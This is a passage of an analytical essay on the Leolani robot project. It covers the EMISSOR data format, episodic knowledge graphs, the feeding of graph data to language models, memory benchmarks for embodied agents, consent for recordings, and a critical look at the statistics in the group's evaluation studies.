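On the output side, a language model needs to make good use of a graph. *Graph-to-Text Approach to Knowledge-Grounded Response Generation in Human–Robot Interaction* (Walker, Ultes and Lison, 2025) tested whether one could, using a Pepper, the same type of robot as Leolani. Participants pushed the robot around an office while it built a graph of rooms, objects and movements, then asked it about the tour.

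The researchers gave GPT-4 the graph as a list of triples in some conversations and as program-generated prose, such as "We spent 27 seconds in that area", in others. Participants rated how factual the replies were on a scale from 1 to 5. In a preprint with nearly the same title, Walker, Ultes and Lison (2023) reported an average of 3.44 for triples and 4.06 for prose. Meta's Llama 2, a smaller model, scored 3.68 with prose.

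The evidence is modest. The researchers recruited 20 people, the first two of whom tried a prototype, and collected 16 conversations with triples and 17 with prose for GPT-4. The difference had a p-value of 0.03 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.1 after it, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers wrote in the preprint that the scores "show" an improvement, and in the published abstract that they "suggest" one.

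In the conversations, GPT-4 often could not work out from triples the order in which the robot had visited the rooms, although the data included the times. It also rarely passed on uncertainty with triples. Words like "may" and "might" appeared 6 times, compared with 40 times with prose. This is a problem for an eKG because the listener never learns of a source's uncertainty if the model leaves it out of the reply.

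Both versions relied on an explicit graph, so the result doesn't count against using one. The test also wasn't purely a comparison of prose with triples, because the program that wrote the prose did much of the reasoning before GPT-4 received the text. It sorted the events by time, added up the minutes and metres, and changed low probabilities into "may have seen". Leolani's developers do something similar when they use queries to select the relevant claims and only then ask a language model to word them. GPT-4 and Llama 2 are old by now, and newer models may handle raw triples better.

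### What a graph leaves out

An explicit graph has a further weakness, which is that someone or something has to decide what to put in it before anyone knows what the agent will need. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Embodied Agents Remember?*, measured the cost of such decisions. In their benchmark, a simulated robot goes through a series of events and later has to answer questions or fetch things from memory, without looking again. The benchmark has 53 tasks in four indoor settings. With Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash as the model, the results were:

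| What the agent could draw on | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No memory | 6% |
| Text notes | 39% |
| Text notes and written descriptions of camera frames | 56–60% |
| Text notes and the camera frames themselves | 70% |
| Text notes, camera frames and scene graphs | 75% |
| The relevant facts, which the researchers wrote out by hand | 100% |

A scene graph records where objects are and which ones are on or inside others. All three models that Wang and colleagues tested got their best total score with the scene graph added, though GPT 5.6 Sol gained only two percentage points over frames alone.

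The perfect score with handwritten facts shows that text was adequate for these tasks when it contained the right facts. The agents that relied on notes and descriptions failed more often because the writer had left out details they needed, such as the colour of a mug. A robot that keeps only triples also loses details that may matter later.

EMISSOR avoids part of this problem by keeping the frames as well as the interpretations. But Leolani's queries search only the eKG, so if no component turned a detail into a triple, the detail stays on disk and Leolani can't retrieve it during a conversation. The benchmark's results suggest giving the language model access to the stored frames too. The identifiers and times that link the two stores would help it find the right frame.

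The benchmark offers less support for the eKG itself. Its scene graphs came from the simulator's own data on the objects the robot had seen, so they had none of the recognition errors that affect Leolani. They also record positions but not who claimed what. The five tasks closest to Leolani's work depend on something a user said, such as which mug was theirs. Scene graphs raised success on these tasks from 63% to 71%, but an agent could solve them without comparing different people's claims.

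## Does EMISSOR make interaction data reproducible?

EMISSOR makes it easier to share a recording and repeat an analysis of it, but it can't make the interaction itself repeatable. Carl would already know where the pills were if he repeated the pills scene with Leolani, and a new participant would ask for them in different words.

Sharing a recording means another laboratory can open the files and tell what each entry stands for. Repeating an analysis means running the same program on those files and getting the same result, or running a different program and comparing the results. Báez Santamaría and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to compare experiments even when the robots and people differed.

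A developer could, for instance, run a new speech recogniser on Carl's stored voice and compare the transcripts. But if a new component changes what Leolani says, Carl's recorded answer no longer fits the conversation. Comparing whole agents therefore requires enough new conversations to average out the differences between people.

### Converted datasets

Báez Santamaría and colleagues released EMISSOR versions of two public datasets, along with the conversion scripts. The datasets are MELD, the collection of scenes from *Friends*, and IEMOCAP, in which ten actors talk in pairs. Taewoon Kim, one of EMISSOR's six authors, did the conversion and describes it in *multimodal datasets*.

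The scripts first sort the original files into video, sound and text. Detection programs then extract features from them. For each face, these include a box, an estimated age and gender, and a list of 512 numbers that a program can compare with those of other faces. A final script writes the features as EMISSOR annotations.

Kim packaged the face programs as Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, so other laboratories can use the same versions. Users must set up the software for the other features themselves, though Kim promised images for these later. Two laboratories could therefore start from the same episode and get different annotations. They can avoid this by downloading the finished files Kim provides, but then they have to trust the original run.

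The conversion doesn't fully supply the links between dialogue and situation that Báez Santamaría's team found missing from MELD. The scripts add boxes and names but link them to identities only by matching names, so someone still has to check the links by hand.

### Viewing and correcting the data

The annotation tool for this checking runs in a web browser and shows a scenario's signals on a timeline. A user can move a signal, and can draw a box on an image or select words and link either to a person or object from a list. The user can also create an identity that is missing from the list and write new triples for the eKG. Researchers call such hand-checked labels gold annotations and use them to train or score programs. The 2021 version handled images, sound and text, but not video, and users had to step through a scenario manually.

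The tool's records could identify more clearly who or what made each annotation. In the CarLani files, the printed annotations on Carl's first sentence list "annotation_tool" as their source and were all created in the same second, so a script probably made them. Someone who found a wrong label couldn't tell from the source whether a person or a program had chosen it. This matters because, according to Báez Santamaría and colleagues, people annotated some of the example data and programs annotated the rest.

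Researchers can also build a scenario without a robot by putting pictures and a written conversation into the folders in order. This is probably the best way to use EMISSOR for a controlled comparison. Two laboratories could give their software the same photographs and the instruction "put it over there", then compare which object each program picks. Because the scenario is fixed, it can test how an agent interprets a remark but not how it recovers when the person corrects it.

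### Licences and consent

According to the 2021 paper, the model, software and converted datasets are under an Apache licence, but the repository has an MIT licence. Both licences allow anyone to use, change and redistribute the code. Apache also explicitly grants patent rights, so a company might want the group to clarify which licence applies.

Rights to the recordings are a bigger obstacle. The software licence doesn't give anyone permission to copy scenes from *Friends*. Kim tells users to get the original data from its owners because "I don't have license to all of the datasets". Researchers can share scripts and, where the owners' terms allow, annotations, but each laboratory has to obtain the footage separately.

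New recordings contain the faces, voices and private remarks of ordinary people. Baier and colleagues built an intention that asks participants for permission to keep the data and share it for research. If someone refuses, the agent deletes the EMISSOR recording and the eKG data after the conversation, because the graph would otherwise still contain what the person said.

This is the right default, but if people refuse more often after an awkward conversation, the recordings shared with other researchers will make the agent look better than it is. Publishing the number of refusals would help readers judge this bias.

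The consent step Baier and colleagues describe also combines two requests. Someone might agree to let the robot remember them but not to let strangers watch the video. Carl also can't consent for his daughter Carla, but the graph would keep what he says about her. The agent can't delete copies held by other laboratories.

### Who uses EMISSOR?

All known uses of EMISSOR come from the Amsterdam group and its teaching. Other laboratories may be using it without having published anything, since anyone can download the code.

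CLTL, Vossen's laboratory at the Vrije Universiteit, is still active. Its *Communicative Robots, 2025* (2025) contains the materials for a master's course at the university. Students use EMISSOR to record conversations with chatbots, add labels for names and emotions, and analyse the results. The materials describe EMISSOR as "frequently used" but don't name any users elsewhere.

The group doesn't always release its own data in EMISSOR's format either. For example, *The SPOTTER Framework*, published from the leolani GitHub account, contains data from 21 people who played a game in Dutch with a robot that an experimenter secretly controlled. The person and the robot saw the same characters in different orders and had to describe them to work out where each one stood in the other's picture. The study is about reference, the problem EMISSOR was built for, and Kruijt, Vossen and Baier worked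 on both the study and EMISSOR.

The release has one plain table per participant. Each row gives an utterance's start and end time, its speaker, the words that describe a character and the character they refer to. EMISSOR uses almost the same fields for a mention, but the release notes describe no scenario folders, sound or video. A table is easier to open and doesn't expose anyone's face. It may be all that other researchers need for a study like this, which makes it harder to persuade them to adopt a richer format.

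### Scoring conversations by their graphs

*Evaluating Agent Interactions Through Episodic Knowledge Graphs* (2022), by Báez Santamaría, Vossen and Baier, is the main test of whether such data supports comparison. They turned nine conversations into episodic knowledge graphs (eKGs) and looked for graph properties that would indicate how well each conversation had gone. Such a measure could partly replace questionnaires, which are slow and give different results with different people.

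| Conversation | How the researchers extracted triples | Turns | Claims | Claims per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students and Leolani (six conversations) | hand-written grammar | 45–83 each | 14–27 each | 0.25–0.38 |
| Blenderbot and Leolani | grammar and spaCy, a language parser | 298 | 6 | 0.02 |
| Blenderbot and Eliza | grammar and spaCy | 207 | 24 | 0.12 |
| Monica and Chandler, from *Friends* | Stanford OpenIE, an extraction program | 243 | 109 | 0.44 |

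The sitcom characters score highest, but a different extractor processed their conversations. The researchers wrote that conversations can be compared when the same instrument is used for all of them. The choice of extractor affects the results, and Monica and Chandler have no perspectives in the graph because Stanford OpenIE doesn't extract any. The 0.44 may likewise reflect an extractor that produces more triples from the same amount of talk. The code and data are public, so another group could test this by running all nine conversations through one extractor.

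The two chatbot conversations did share an extractor, and here the graph was informative. Blenderbot kept repeating to Leolani that it had a dog, and the number of mentions per claim rose steeply, so a researcher could have spotted the problem without reading 298 turns. But Blenderbot dates from 2020 and Eliza is far older, so the result is weak evidence of how current models would behave.

The student conversations were also easier than ordinary ones. Three groups of students each talked to Leolani twice to introduce themselves, after the researchers had told them which kinds of sentences it could turn into triples. The researchers acknowledged that conversations would be "more cumbersome" with people who didn't know this.

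In one printed conversation, a student adapts to the robot's broken English. Leolani asks, "Has thomas experience touch?" and the student replies, "I have experience touch." The list of items extracted from the student conversations includes "experience-touch", which counts as much toward the number of claims per turn as the student's later remark about liking sushi.

### Do the graph scores match people's ratings?

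The students rated Leolani's replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities and overall. The average overall rating was 2.73. Only 17 of the 48 averages for individual qualities exceed 3, the midpoint of the scale, although the researchers wrote that most ratings were above mid-range.

The researchers calculated 62 measures of the graphs and kept 24, since many of the others overlapped. Two came closest to the students' ratings. Average degree is the number of links that an item in the graph has on average, and sparseness concerns how few of the possible links exist. The researchers compared both with USR, an automatic score that uses a language model to judge how well a reply fits the preceding text. A correlation of 1 or −1 would be a perfect match and 0 would be none:

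| Students' rating | USR | Sparseness | Average degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.088 | 0.194 | 0.120 |
| Fluent | −0.039 | −0.061 | 0.184 |
| Engaging | 0.076 | 0.145 | 0.158 |
| Semantically appropriate | 0.053 | 0.076 | 0.124 |
| Specific | 0.072 | 0.067 | 0.124 |
| Understandable | −0.013 | 0.050 | 0.119 |
| Interesting | 0.148 | 0.077 | 0.088 |
| Correct | 0.128 | 0.040 | 0.071 |
| Relevant | 0.091 | 0.062 | 0.055 |

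The researchers concluded that their method correlates better with human judgement than USR does, and that overall ratings "highly correlate" with sparseness. The second claim is wrong by their own figures. A correlation of 0.194 accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings, and every figure in the table is below 0.2.

The first claim is weak. Sparseness has a higher correlation with the overall rating than USR, but the researchers picked it as the best of many graph measures on the same six conversations. Some measure would probably have correlated well by chance. Even if each of Leolani's roughly 200 turns counted as an independent observation, a gap of 0.1 between two correlations would be unremarkable. USR also correlated better than both graph measures with ratings of whether replies were interesting, relevant and correct.

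The researchers pointed out that USR was also at a disadvantage. Its developers had trained it on a different set of conversations, where an earlier study found a correlation of 0.3 between its scores and human ratings. Nothing in that training data resembles the odd questions Leolani asks because of gaps in its graph.

The direction of the results is also unclear. According to the text, overall ratings rise as graphs become less sparse, which should produce a negative correlation between sparseness and ratings, but the table gives a positive one. The text also associates fluent conversations with a low average degree, while the table gives a positive correlation of 0.184.

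Both could be true if the table compares individual turns and the text compares whole conversations. Sparseness falls as a conversation goes on, so students who gave their best ratings early would produce a positive figure. The researchers don't discuss this. They also describe 2.57 as the lowest overall rating for a conversation, but their results include a 2.35 and a 2.12. Without an explanation for the conflicting signs, another laboratory wouldn't know whether to aim for a sparser or a denser graph.

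Báez Santamaría, Vossen and Baier were more careful about other limits. They said that the method can't yet give a conversation an absolute score, only compare it with others. They attributed some outliers to differences between the student groups, and planned to validate the measures on benchmark datasets. They reported that the measures of conflict were uninformative because the short conversations contained no conflicting information. So the study did not test the eKG's most distinctive feature, its ability to store contradictory claims.

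### Would another interpreter agree?

A hand-written grammar should produce the same triples from the same sentence every time. Language models, which the group has since used for some of this work, may not, and a company can withdraw a model. EMISSOR saves the interpretation next to the signal, so a researcher can recalculate a score from the stored triples years later. The calculation is repeatable, but another person or program might have interpreted the conversation differently.

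*Human-Agent Co-Construction of Episodic Memories* (Kniele, Donatelli and colleagues, 2025), which Vossen co-authored, reports a relevant pilot. The pilot did not use EMISSOR, so it tests the problem of reproducing interaction data but not whether the platform solves it.

The researchers paired a person's description of each of five wordless comics with one by Gemini, Google's language model. The two descriptions represented a human's and an agent's memories of the same events. Gemini then sorted the details into overlap (in both accounts), complement (in only one, without contradicting the other) and conflict. In a second version, the researchers removed one panel from each side, so that the human and the agent had each missed something. The two versions produced ten summaries for people to check.

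Four annotators worked in pairs, and each pair marked the errors in five summaries. Their agreement averaged 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though two marked passages counted as a match if they shared a single word. The researchers then asked one annotator to review a partner's marks and added those the annotator agreed with, which raised the score to 0.38. The score could hardly have fallen, since the review only added agreements, and seeing the partner's marks may have influenced the annotator.

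The annotators had to find the errors and mark where each one started and ended, without a fixed list of passages to judge. The agreement score of 0.18 therefore doesn't mean that people agree only 18% of the time on whether two memories conflict. Some of the disagreement arose because annotators missed errors. According to Kniele and colleagues, most of the disagreement that remained after the review came from different views about what a description implies.

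In one comic, two spies walk to a table "shoulder to shoulder" in one account and "grapple and wrestle" in the other. Gemini labeled the accounts complementary, but both annotators labeled them conflicting. Kniele and colleagues thought either answer was defensible, because people can wrestle while walking side by side. In another case, one account described the spies leaving the table and the other described the tea service as "abandoned". Gemini treated these as separate details, while an annotator argued that they meant the same thing.

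The sample is tiny, and a newer model might sort the details better. But the annotators would still disagree, which is the more serious problem for a shared dataset. A gold annotation requires a single right answer. The question of whose face is in a box usually has one, but the question of whether two people contradict each other may not. EMISSOR's format allows several annotations on the same segment, so a dataset could keep both readings of the spies' walk. To use them, a researcher would need the source field to name the annotators as well as the tool.
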